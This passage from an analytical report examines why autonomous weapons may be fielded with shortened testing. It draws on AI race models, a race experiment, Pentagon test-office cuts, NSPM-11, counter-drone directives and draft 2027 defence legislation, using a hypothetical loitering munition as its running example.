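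### Why more competitors and more information can raise risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

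If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses

s = μ / (en)

up to a maximum of 1. More teams mean less safety because a team's precautions only matter if it wins, and in a crowded race it probably won't. Cutting them still improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

Information changes the choice. If all capabilities are public, the leading team looks at its advantage over the second, Δ, and sets its safety level at Δ/e, again up to 1. With an enmity of 1 and an advantage of 0.3, it accepts a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Teams that cannot see how close the race is have no such reason to cut their precautions. The formulas give these chances of disaster when the enmity is 1 and μ is 2:

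| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Both effects have exceptions. Making capabilities public can reduce the danger. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger when capabilities are private and skill matters much more than haste, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom beats several others.

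The model assumes that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck and apply the idea to two states that are developing a dangerous military technology. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m is the race's "decisiveness". A lead of 0.1 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning if m is 5, and a 99 per cent chance if m is 50. Decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety is more likely to win the race.

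Luck also changes the effect of information. Two states compete less when public information reveals that they are far apart, but it can also reveal that they are close, which leads them to cut safety sharply. In one set of simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information was safer than private information when decisiveness was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Publishing test results could therefore calm a rivalry over an uncertain new technology but intensify one between evenly matched sides over a mature technology.

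The "missile gap" is a historical example of private information between rivals. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that it was far behind. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The episode is good evidence that a false belief about a rival can speed up an arms programme. It is much weaker evidence that such a belief makes engineers neglect safety, because a larger arsenal does not show that they skipped tests.

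Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that states would cut many corners to get a new fighter jet or tank, even against a bitter rival, because coming second would do them little harm. The same is arguably true of the munition, because other weapons already destroy tanks and a rival could probably copy it. But a state losing a war may see a few months' advantage as vital, so the prediction depends on the military situation as well as the technology.

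### Rivals who can watch and respond

In both Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models, competitors choose their safety level once. Real states can react to what a rival does, which gives information another role.

Suppose the two states play the first game again with each new version of the munition. Each promises to wait, but will field every later version early if the other cheats. Cheating brings 4 points once, followed by −6 in every later round. If a state values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, the threat deters cheating when δ is at least 0.4. If the rival discovers the cheating one round late, the cheating state gets 4 points twice, and δ must be at least 0.63. Concealment therefore makes restraint harder to maintain, which is a problem for weapons like the munition because a software update could remove the need for the operator's approval without changing anything a rival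 could photograph.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model of two AI companies. Each company can change how fast it develops its technology at any time, while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the leading company's technology gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. At low risk, a race is the only stable outcome of the kind they study. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and at high risk, racing is no longer stable. If companies can hide their progress for a time, restraint becomes harder to sustain because a company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

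This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information usually increases the danger. In a race with a single choice, a team can use information to see how much it would gain by cutting safety, but in a continuing rivalry it can also use information to punish a cheat. Developing successive versions of a weapon is closer to a continuing rivalry, so openness about testing probably helps more often than the 2013 model implies.

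Other extensions change the structure of the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) divide a fixed pool of resources among companies and find that with more companies, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Beyond a certain number, companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, much like the two states that end at −6. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable.

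All these models leave out the main purpose of testing, which is to find out how safe a weapon is. The competitors in them choose a safety level and know what it is, but the makers of a real munition run trials because they do not know how often it will attack a tractor. An untested munition might turn out to be safe. The models can help explain why a government would accept a risk it knows about, but not why it would misjudge a risk that has not been measured.

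### An experiment with a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on volunteers in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Pairs of players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

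The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more careful. They found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices. In a further analysis of 338 players, people were substantially more likely to choose unsafe development right after their opponent had done so.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just chosen safe development, players who were further ahead were less likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. The experiment gives moderate support to the second game, in which each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other, but little support to the idea that people calculate the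 harm an accident would do and compare it with a threshold. Defence ministries have staff who do such calculations, so they may behave differently from volunteers.

### Pressures inside a state

The models treat each state as a single decision-maker. In practice, a manufacturer, a programme office and an army unit all influence when a weapon enters service, and each bears only some of the consequences of an accident.

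Suppose the munition's manufacturer receives £50 million on delivery, and flight trials cost it £1 million a month. Two more years of trials would cost £24 million and delay the payment. If the contract doesn't make the manufacturer pay for accidents, its main financial reasons to continue testing are its reputation and the hope of further orders. The government could give it another reason by withholding part of the payment until an independent assessor accepts the safety case.

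An official whose superiors judge programmes by their delivery dates has a similar incentive. In the second game, the state's loss from accidents was 12 points, high enough for it to wait if its rival did. Suppose the official expects to change jobs before most accidents happen, and so counts only a quarter of that loss, or 3 points. Fielding early then looks better to the official whatever the rival does. By leaving the decision to this official, the state turns a situation in which both sides could have waited into a prisoner's dilemma.

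Units at the front want equipment now because their soldiers suffer if it is late. They may be right, as the delays to the Nimrod's replacement show. They are also exposed to friendly fire, so they have a strong interest in some kinds of safety. But a unit that asks for the munition knows much more about its own need than about the software's errors, so its request is poor evidence that the munition is ready.

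Deadlines can reduce testing, as they did for the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, recounts that four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Government investigators found that schedule pressure had led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing all the testing they could. Scharre mentions no rival aircraft, so pressure inside a state may be enough to cut testing short, although one programme cannot show how common this is.

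Incentives can also cause delay. An official who would be blamed for an accident but not for a late delivery has a reason to keep testing after the results stop being useful. A programme can also be both rushed and slow. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, yet took 25 years to go from conception to deployment. A long programme therefore does not prove that the testing was thorough.

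### Whether an unreliable weapon gives a lead

The worked games assume that a weapon fielded early will work. If it doesn't, fielding it early may be self-defeating. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that poorly performing military AI could cause strategic and tactical mistakes. In a race model from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), if others find out that a developer ignored safety, nobody adopts its product and it gains nothing.

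The first game can include this possibility. Let f be the probability that the early munition proves useless, and keep the accident cost at 6. Early fielding then improves a state's expected result by

10(1 − f) − 6

whatever the rival does. Above a failure probability of 40 per cent, both states do better by waiting. This is a strong argument, because it appeals to a government's military interest and requires no concern for the rival or for civilians.

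The argument has two weaknesses. First, the munition could be both effective and dangerous. If it destroyed most of the tanks it found but also attacked tractors, it would still give a lead. Second, a government may not know f, because it would learn f from the tests it is thinking of skipping. The argument works best when early trials have already shown that the weapon performs badly.

Commanders are another check on early fielding. Armed forces want equipment they can trust, and Scharre notes that military specifications often make systems tougher than civilian ones, but larger, heavier or harder to use. A commander who has seen the munition dive at a harvester may decide not to use the rest. Similarly, the firing restriction that followed the Patriot accidents took away much of the speed that the army had gained from automation.

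In that case, the distrust came only after the deaths. Commanders can reject a weapon they know to be unreliable, but a rare error may stay hidden until the weapon is in wide use. Armed forces are also used to accidents. According to Scharre, accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 US service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32 per cent of all deaths in the services. An organisation that treats some accidental deaths as unavoidable may give accidents less weight than outsiders would.

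A rival's speed can also make a poor weapon look attractive. In 2016 the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, Robert Work, asked how the United States should respond if competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Speed is an advantage against an incoming missile, but it matters much less for a munition that has thirty minutes to search a field, so the case for accepting worse decisions is weak there.

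### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre objects to the phrase "arms race" for military AI. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two or more countries increase their military spending abnormally fast because of pressure from each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget, and concludes this was far too little to qualify.

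He is right that the label needs evidence. But a share of one year's budget does not measure growth, and the figure is now old. It also covers all AI, so it could hide a rapid rise in spending on autonomous weapons.

The two-state game doesn't require an arms race in Wallace's sense, because states can hurry a cheap weapon into service without a large rise in spending. Scharre himself warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which states cut testing because they fear that others will field AI first. Alarming language could make such a race more likely. In the second game, a state needed to be 50 per cent sure that its rival would wait, but it needs to be 80 per cent sure if talk of an arms race raises the loss it fears from 14 to 20.

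### What records could confirm or refute

Programme records could help to separate these explanations, which make different predictions about when testing gets shorter and which weapons are affected.

| Explanation | Records that would support it | Records that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a rival's lead | Officials cut tests soon after learning of a rival's progress | Cuts are as common in programmes with no close rival |
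| Lack of assurance | Officials keep to test schedules when they have good evidence that a rival is waiting | Such evidence makes no difference |
| Low accident cost | Weapons that mainly endanger foreigners get less testing than those that endanger the user's own troops | Both get similar testing |
| Decisive advantage | Officials cut more tests for new kinds of weapon than for improved versions of old ones | The cuts are similar |
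| Deadlines and payments | Testing ends near budget or contract dates, whatever rivals are doing | Dates move when tests reveal problems |
| Unreliability deters haste | Commanders reject or withdraw weapons with poor test results | Weapons with known serious faults stay in use |

Officials' stated reasons for fielding a weapon early are, on their own, weak evidence of their motives. An official who has missed a deadline may find it easier to talk about a foreign threat than about a contract. Officials may also have several motives at once. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) quotes Ukraine's defence minister on the need to "outperform Russia in every technological cycle", but also gives jamming as a reason for more autonomy, and jamming would be a problem even if Russia had no autonomous weapons. The order of events is more informative. If a programme office cancelled its trials in March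 and first heard of a rival's weapon in May, that weapon did not cause the cancellation.

Researchers would also need records of programmes that finished their tests on time. If they studied only rushed weapons, rivalry could look like the cause even if most programmes facing equally intense rivalry had completed their tests.

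## Rule changes, budgets and programme records

Most records that would explain why a programme shortened its tests are secret, but memoranda, audits and draft laws from 2025 and 2026 show several ways it can happen. Official records document the use of some, and people in a position to know allege the use of others. The rest are only possible, because the rules permit them but outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has used them.

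### Waived reviews and exempt weapons

The most direct shortcut for the loitering munition would be a waiver of the senior review. No waiver has become public, so for now this is only a possibility. The Pentagon has to notify the congressional defence committees of waivers, but the committees don't have to pass the notices on, so outsiders might not know how many waivers were granted in a given year, if any.

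The directive sets no time limit on a waiver, but the administration has set one for a different kind of exception. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which the president signed on 5 June, requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its AI policies. Agencies may make exceptions for national security, but for no more than a year, and the agency head must report each one in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Weapon waivers could have the same time limit.

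A programme office could also avoid the senior review by classing an autonomous weapon as semi-autonomous. The overlapping definitions make this possible, as the Altius drone showed. To establish that a classification was false, an investigator would need the decision itself and the software settings it relied on, because a dispute over the classification is not evidence that it was false.

Exemptions from senior review matter a great deal for weapons that shoot down or jam drones, which the Pentagon is now buying urgently. An autonomous jammer needs no such review, and neither does a supervised gun that protects a staffed base from a sudden drone attack. The rules therefore allow much of this equipment to reach units without senior officials seeing it. It must still be tested, but the tests have to cover different dangers from the munition's, such as an interceptor missing its target over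 an American base and coming down in the next town.

### Rapid purchasing

The services use faster purchasing routes, and the main one for prototypes is the "middle tier of acquisition", which skips some traditional procurement steps. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how closely the Pentagon's independent test office follows these programmes. In February 2026 the test office had 15 of roughly 110 active efforts on its oversight list, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Two years earlier it had received $10.6 million specifically to expand this oversight.

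The services run their own trials, so the other 95 or so programmes may have been tested, but nobody outside the service that wants the weapon reviews the results. Staff at the test office told GAO (2026) that the services could use the middle tier to avoid some operational tests and some live-fire tests, which check how much damage a weapon does and how well equipment survives a hit. They did not name a programme that had done this, so it is only a possibility so far. Because the staff know the incentives well, it is more plausible than if outsiders had suggested it.

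Another GAO audit, from July 2026, found that 18 of 40 programmes entered rapid prototyping with immature technology between 2018 and 2025, and that seven of eight current programmes still had it, according to SimIS's *GAO* (2026), a company's summary of the audit. Engineers build prototypes to find out whether something works, so immature technology is acceptable at the start, but it becomes a problem if the fielding date stays fixed while the technology keeps changing. If the munition's makers are still rewriting the recognition software in the fifth month of a six-month programme, most of their flights will have tested software that has since changed. According to the summary, the average time to deliver a capability is more than 12 years, so starting early doesn't guarantee an early finish.

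The senior review still applies under the middle tier, so the munition would need approval before a unit could use it in combat. A programme office that thinks of its product as "only a prototype" could overlook this, and there might be nobody from the test office to point it out.

### Buying before the tests end

Governments sometimes order a weapon in quantity while it is still being tested. This is documented for the F-35, a crewed aircraft that went into production before its first test flight. The United States may be doing the same with autonomous weapons, but the public evidence does not confirm it.

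The danger depends on when faults appear. Suppose the munition's true rate of unintended engagements is 1 in 250 flights, four times the limit its makers set, and they plan 600 flights. There is a 67 per cent chance that the first 100 flights produce no unintended engagements. If they produce none and the army then signs a contract for 5,000 munitions, there is an 87 per cent chance of at least one in the remaining 500 flights. The army could then pay for repairs, cancel at a cost or decide that one failure is acceptable. Officials who have just defended the purchase to their superiors may prefer the last option.

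Early orders also have advantages. A factory that waits for the final report may lose its workers and suppliers, and a country expecting an invasion may need the stock. Buying weapons early but delaying their use can preserve most of this benefit. A draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would prohibit trainee pilots from flying the T-7, a new jet trainer, until testing and corrective actions are complete. The army could likewise keep the munitions in a depot until they pass testing. That rule would be harder to keep in a war, when the depot is full and the front is short of weapons.

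Numerical production targets add to the pressure to field prototypes early. Replicator was the Pentagon's plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles by 2026, and Bajak reported in 2023 that it faced immense technical and staffing challenges. A manager with such a target can show progress by counting vehicles. A trial that reveals a fault lowers the count, even though trials are meant to find faults. If the target counted only vehicles that had passed a stated test, the manager would have a reason to finish the trials.

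### A smaller test office

The cuts to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation are the best-documented change of all. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or that the law did not require, and to reduce its civilian staff. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after:

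| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office lost two-thirds of its posts within a month and later regained a quarter of the lost posts. Cyber assessment is almost back to its old size, but land warfare, which would probably cover an army's loitering munition, has 5 posts, down from 19. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports a cut of nearly 100 civilian posts, which is more than the office ever had according to GAO's table.

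The oversight list shrank as well. It held 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. GAO attributes the drop to several factors, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. Still, the numbers fit together. Before the cuts there were about three programmes on the list for every civilian post. With 45 posts and the shorter list there are 3.8, and with the old list there would have been almost six. The remaining staff were spared a doubled workload largely because the office was watching fewer weapons. (These ratios are rough, since some posts are managerial and contractors do much of the analysis.)

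A stoppage on a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months, and a loss of secure workspace made it harder to oversee classified programmes. An autonomous weapon is quite likely to be classified, so a shortage of secure rooms could hinder its oversight as much as a shortage of people.

The size of the cuts to the office's budget is less clear. A letter about the GAO review from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a June 2025 USNI News headline that put the cut at 80 per cent. The Arms Control Association reported a year later that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funds by two-thirds. The figures come from different years and may use different baselines, so they can't simply be combined, but both describe a very large reduction.

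Hegseth's order rests on the idea that some of the office's work duplicated work done elsewhere, which may be true of particular tasks. Its other criterion, whether the law requires a function, is a poor guide to that function's value. The clearest legal requirements apply to the largest programmes, and GAO suggests that Congress consider whether explicit requirements are needed for the office to oversee middle-tier programmes in some form. A cheap munition bought through a rapid route would be among the easiest programmes to drop from oversight, although its software might need more scrutiny than a new truck that costs many times as much.

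GAO concluded from staffing data, documents and interviews that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth" of the oversight the office can provide. It did not count faults that reached troops before and after the cuts, and it would have been too early to do so. The audit is strong evidence that fewer outsiders are reading test plans, but much weaker evidence of how many bad weapons will get through as a result. An official with time to read the munition's plan might notice that every trial takes place in a dry summer and ask for flights over snow. Without that official, the munition would be tested only in dry summer conditions, and the report would still look complete.

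### Ninety days to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. No revised text appears to be public, and it is unclear whether officials missed the deadline or finished a version they have not released. The update may weaken the directive, but this is not documented.

The administration gives two main reasons for the memorandum. It blames earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI and made the armed forces depend on single suppliers. It also argues that competitors have kept developing autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* adds that AI can protect troops and enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians. The argument about competitors resembles the fear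 of a rival's lead described in the race models, but such a general statement does not show that officials cut a particular test because of a competitor.

The memorandum also sets real assurance requirements. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test, evaluate, verify and validate them. "Robustness" includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, which the York method also covers. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by the first head of responsible AI at the National Security Agency, denies that the memorandum is deregulation, which is fair on the text alone.

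"Controllability" could turn out to be a strict test. The memorandum defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Once jamming cuts the munition's radio link, nobody can monitor or correct it until it has exploded or landed. The munition might therefore fail under a literal reading, but pass under a looser one that counts the army's ability to correct the software before the next launch. The revised directive would have to settle which reading applies, because the two lead to very different weapons.

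Oddly, the new directive was due after 90 days, a month before the standard methods for testing national security AI that it might refer to. Those methods and a joint strategy for managing AI risk were due after 120 days. The memorandum also orders annual reviews, which could correct any mismatch later, but they would come too late for a weapon that officials approved in the meantime.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after the president signed the memorandum. The letter from the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) asks six questions, and the memorandum answers few of them:

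| Gallego's question | Closest provision in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| How will the new directive prevent friendly fire? | AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable |
| Has the department assessed whether enemies want to use incidents to undermine American access to allied territory? | None |
| How does it balance speed against enemy manipulation? | Security tests and a joint strategy on AI risk |
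| What protects civilians in host countries? | A general aim of minimising harm to civilians |
| Do allies receive briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory? | A strategy to share findings about foreign AI threats with allies |
| Who works on reducing civilian harm? | None |

Staffing and briefings belong in departmental rules, so it would be unfair to expect a presidential memorandum to cover them. The questions are still a good checklist for those rules.

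The second and third questions imply that an enemy may want an American weapon to hit the wrong target. If the enemy found a pattern of mud and tarpaulin that the munition misidentifies as a tank, it could arrange for the pattern to appear on the lorries of an American ally. One attack on them might lead the ally to close its airspace or bases to American forces. The harm from a launch error would then go far beyond the lost lorries, and a hastily fielded weapon would be an obvious choice for this tactic. A safety case that counted only accidental confusion would underestimate the danger.

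Gallego asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS interviewed him a week after the letter. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told the same outlet that any policy would be out of date within six months and that the United States has to be able to respond to its adversaries' new capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the previous revision, was not very worried about the new one because he trusts the armed forces to prioritise reliability. The Patriot record gives some reason to doubt that they will, since the army had evidence of a problem for years and did not fix it. Horowitz also wants Congress to require human judgment about the use of force by law, which is a stronger position because a later memorandum could not remove the requirement.

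### Counter-drone weapons and the "risk of inaction"

Unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases, sometimes apparently in coordinated swarms. On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a five-page memorandum to speed up efforts to provide equipment that can stop them. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that reviewers must now treat delays to counter-drone requests as operational risks. Under a corrected version dated 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

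Recording the harm delay can cause is sensible because it informs the people who decide. A base without a jammer is also in danger, and a reviewer who delays a request for three months may never see the consequences.

The reported rule covers only one kind of mistake. If a reviewer refuses a request because the interceptor has never flown near an airport, the task force records the refusal, but it records nothing if the reviewer approves the request. After a few months, its records will contain many examples of caution and none of haste, whichever has done more harm. The Pentagon could easily correct this by also recording approvals that led to an accident, a near miss or a withdrawal.

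Most of the other changes speed up administration. Hegseth asked for faster approval of radio frequencies and for a single process to authorise equipment to run on military networks, which would take days or weeks instead of months. The faster process is for "tested, validated systems", so as worded it does not change the tests. The protection this wording gives depends on who decides whether a system has passed and what standard they use.

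The task force will also keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures. This could improve safety reviews, because staff at a base in Texas would not have to repeat work already done at a base in Virginia. But a hurried reviewer might also copy a hazard assessment without checking that it applies. An assessment for an interceptor on a desert range does not cover the same interceptor beside a motorway.

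Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the corrected version omits a line about coordinating "a fielding review" with the help of a particular government lawyer. The deletion is less alarming than it looks. According to a footnote, it was made to remove references to that lawyer's post, and completed legal reviews must still go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. Vincent does not allege that the review itself was abolished.

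### A new command with a deadline

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the services' scattered drone work under one four-star officer. The stated reason is that the purchasing system can't keep up with the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The Pentagon had already created a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems in June (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

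The command's planners set out their timetable in a memo of 30 November, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. They had until 4 December to send instructions to the armed forces and have until 31 December to confer with Congress about the command's powers. The choice of commander has to reach the president by 7 January, and the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. None of the reported milestones concerns testing. According to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law.

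These deadlines apply to an organisation and don't require any weapon to be ready. They could still affect weapons, because the commanders of a new headquarters will want weapons to use. In the ten months between the memo and the opening date, the munition's makers could fly 1,000 trials at their usual pace. If none failed, the results would support a failure rate below about 1 in 330, which is about three times their target of 1 in 1,000. A commander who wanted the munition on opening day would have to accept the weaker figure or restrict how units used it.

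Who will run the tests matters more. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a similar robotics command whose commander would be the main operational test authority for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The commander could also buy limited numbers of prototypes for testing. Putting testers near users would help operators see problems early and designers hear about them. But the same officer would be responsible for getting autonomous weapons into service and for judging whether they work, and the Pentagon's independent test office, at half its former size, would have fewer people to challenge those judgments.

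### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Some of the software in future weapons may come from commercial AI companies, whose contracts can restrict what the armed forces do with it. In January 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum on making the armed forces "AI-first" and speeding up adoption. The same month, the Pentagon ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reads the order as implying that the department would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

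Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon responded with what the association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". NSPM-11 later turned part of the government's position into general policy by requiring agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without approval.

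The government's argument is serious, because an elected government, unlike a company, answers for its wars, and soldiers can't rely on a system that a supplier might switch off during a battle. The ban on unapproved changes also helps a safety case. If a supplier could replace the model inside the munition without telling the army, every earlier trial would be in doubt.

"Lawful", however, is a much lower standard than "acceptably safe". The munition could repeatedly attack harvesters by honest mistake without anyone breaking the law. A supplier may also know of weaknesses in its model that the buyer has not found. A supplier's refusal to allow a use may be a political choice or a technical warning, and a contract clause does not show which. The buyer should at least ask for the reasons and any supporting test results, and treat a credible warning as a defeater to be resolved in the safety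 case.

This dispute is evidence of pressure to remove limits on use, but not of a shortened evaluation, since nothing public connects it to a weapon that skipped its tests. The models at issue are general-purpose systems that do far more than pick out tanks in a camera image, so evidence about them, whether favourable or unfavourable, would transfer poorly to the munition.

### What Congress may put into law

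Congress also wants speed. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the "lagging pace" at which the armed forces buy new technology. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence policy bill, completed on 10 June, largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. The draft would also put the existing senior review into law, so that no secretary could abolish it by rewriting a directive.

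The committee added test criteria that would require the Pentagon's test office to ensure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". For the munition, this would mean trials against a team that changes its decoys after seeing which ones succeed. According to PolicyRisk, testing and oversight rules would apply before prototyping, which is earlier than the present senior review, as well as before formal development and fielding. But the same budget cycle would cut the test office's funds by two-thirds. If the office lacks the people to carry out its legal duty, it could sign off weapons without scrutinising them, as happened with the Nimrod.

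Weapons would also have to record the data and logic they use to choose targets. The munition would have to transmit these records before the dive, and a flight might still leave no record if the signal were jammed.

The incident repository may be the most useful of the committee's proposals. It would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which accident inquiries tend to overlook. If a munition locks on to a tractor and the operator stops it with two seconds to spare, engineers can learn almost as much as they would from a strike, and nobody is killed. The repository would also need the number of launches to turn these reports into a failure rate. Otherwise, a unit that reports honestly would look worse than one that doesn't report its incidents.

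*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) recorded that by mid-October the House had passed its version of the bill, while the Senate's was still the committee's text. The latest text is the House bill that would restrict the T-7. It is dated 8 December 2026 and has no bill number yet, so it is a proposal and not law. Several of its section titles concern testing. One covers the test office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, another a repository for test data and regional test centres, and a third an "alternative" route for testing certain programmes. Others cover standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small drones, and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships.

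None of the section titles on procurement, research and testing refers to a senior review of autonomous weapons or to an incident repository. The test-data repository is separate, and closer to GAO's suggestion that the Pentagon stop relying on a contractor to store its results. Negotiators may still have kept the Senate committee's rules, because lawmakers often put such provisions elsewhere. Last year's provision on waivers was section 1061, among the general provisions, and a House Armed Services Committee draft covered updates to autonomous-weapons policy in section 1513. It is therefore unconfirmed whether the review and the incident repository survived, and either could still change before the president signs a bill.

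### Less testing or less paperwork

In these records, moving faster has removed different things. Quicker approval of radio frequencies removes waiting time and perhaps some forms, without making a drone interceptor less safe. The cuts to the test office removed scrutiny of tests and possibly some tests that its staff would have demanded. Entering rapid prototyping with immature technology leaves more to test later, which is harmless only if the schedule includes time for those tests.

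There is no public count of planned and completed tests for any American autonomous weapon. Investigators had such a count for the V-22 Osprey, which showed that 33 of 103 planned tests had been completed. Without similar figures for autonomous weapons, the claim that haste has already reduced their testing remains unproved. It is plausible, because the pressure and the loss of oversight are both documented. But staff under pressure can also work weekends or drop features in order to finish the tests.

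The phrase "only paperwork" can also mislead, because a safety case's argument and list of hazards are themselves documents. An official might save everyone an hour by cutting a form that asks for the same serial number three times, or might cut the page on which engineers explain why forty flights over farmland are enough, which is the part a reviewer most needs. A progress report would list either cut as a reduction in bureaucracy.

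Audits of the Pentagon's AI governance point to a different weakness, late rules and plans. In November 2024, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the department's AI office was overdue with its AI policy and a plan to carry out its AI strategy. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), a blog post about a later GAO audit, reports that an AI oversight office is 70 per cent understaffed and that nearly half of a responsible-AI plan is unfinished. The blog is a weak source for these figures, and neither audit was about weapon tests. Still, the audits suggest that the department sets deadlines for adopting AI more easily than it meets its own deadlines for governing it.

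Speed and testing do not have to conflict. GAO has recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it first plans a purchase, test in repeated rounds using detailed computer models, and ask users for their views throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. A tester who joined the munition's programme at the start could have asked for a transmitter that sends the last camera image before impact. Adding it to the design might take a week, but retrofitting 5,000 finished munitions could take longer than the trials the army was trying to avoid.

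## What wartime use shows

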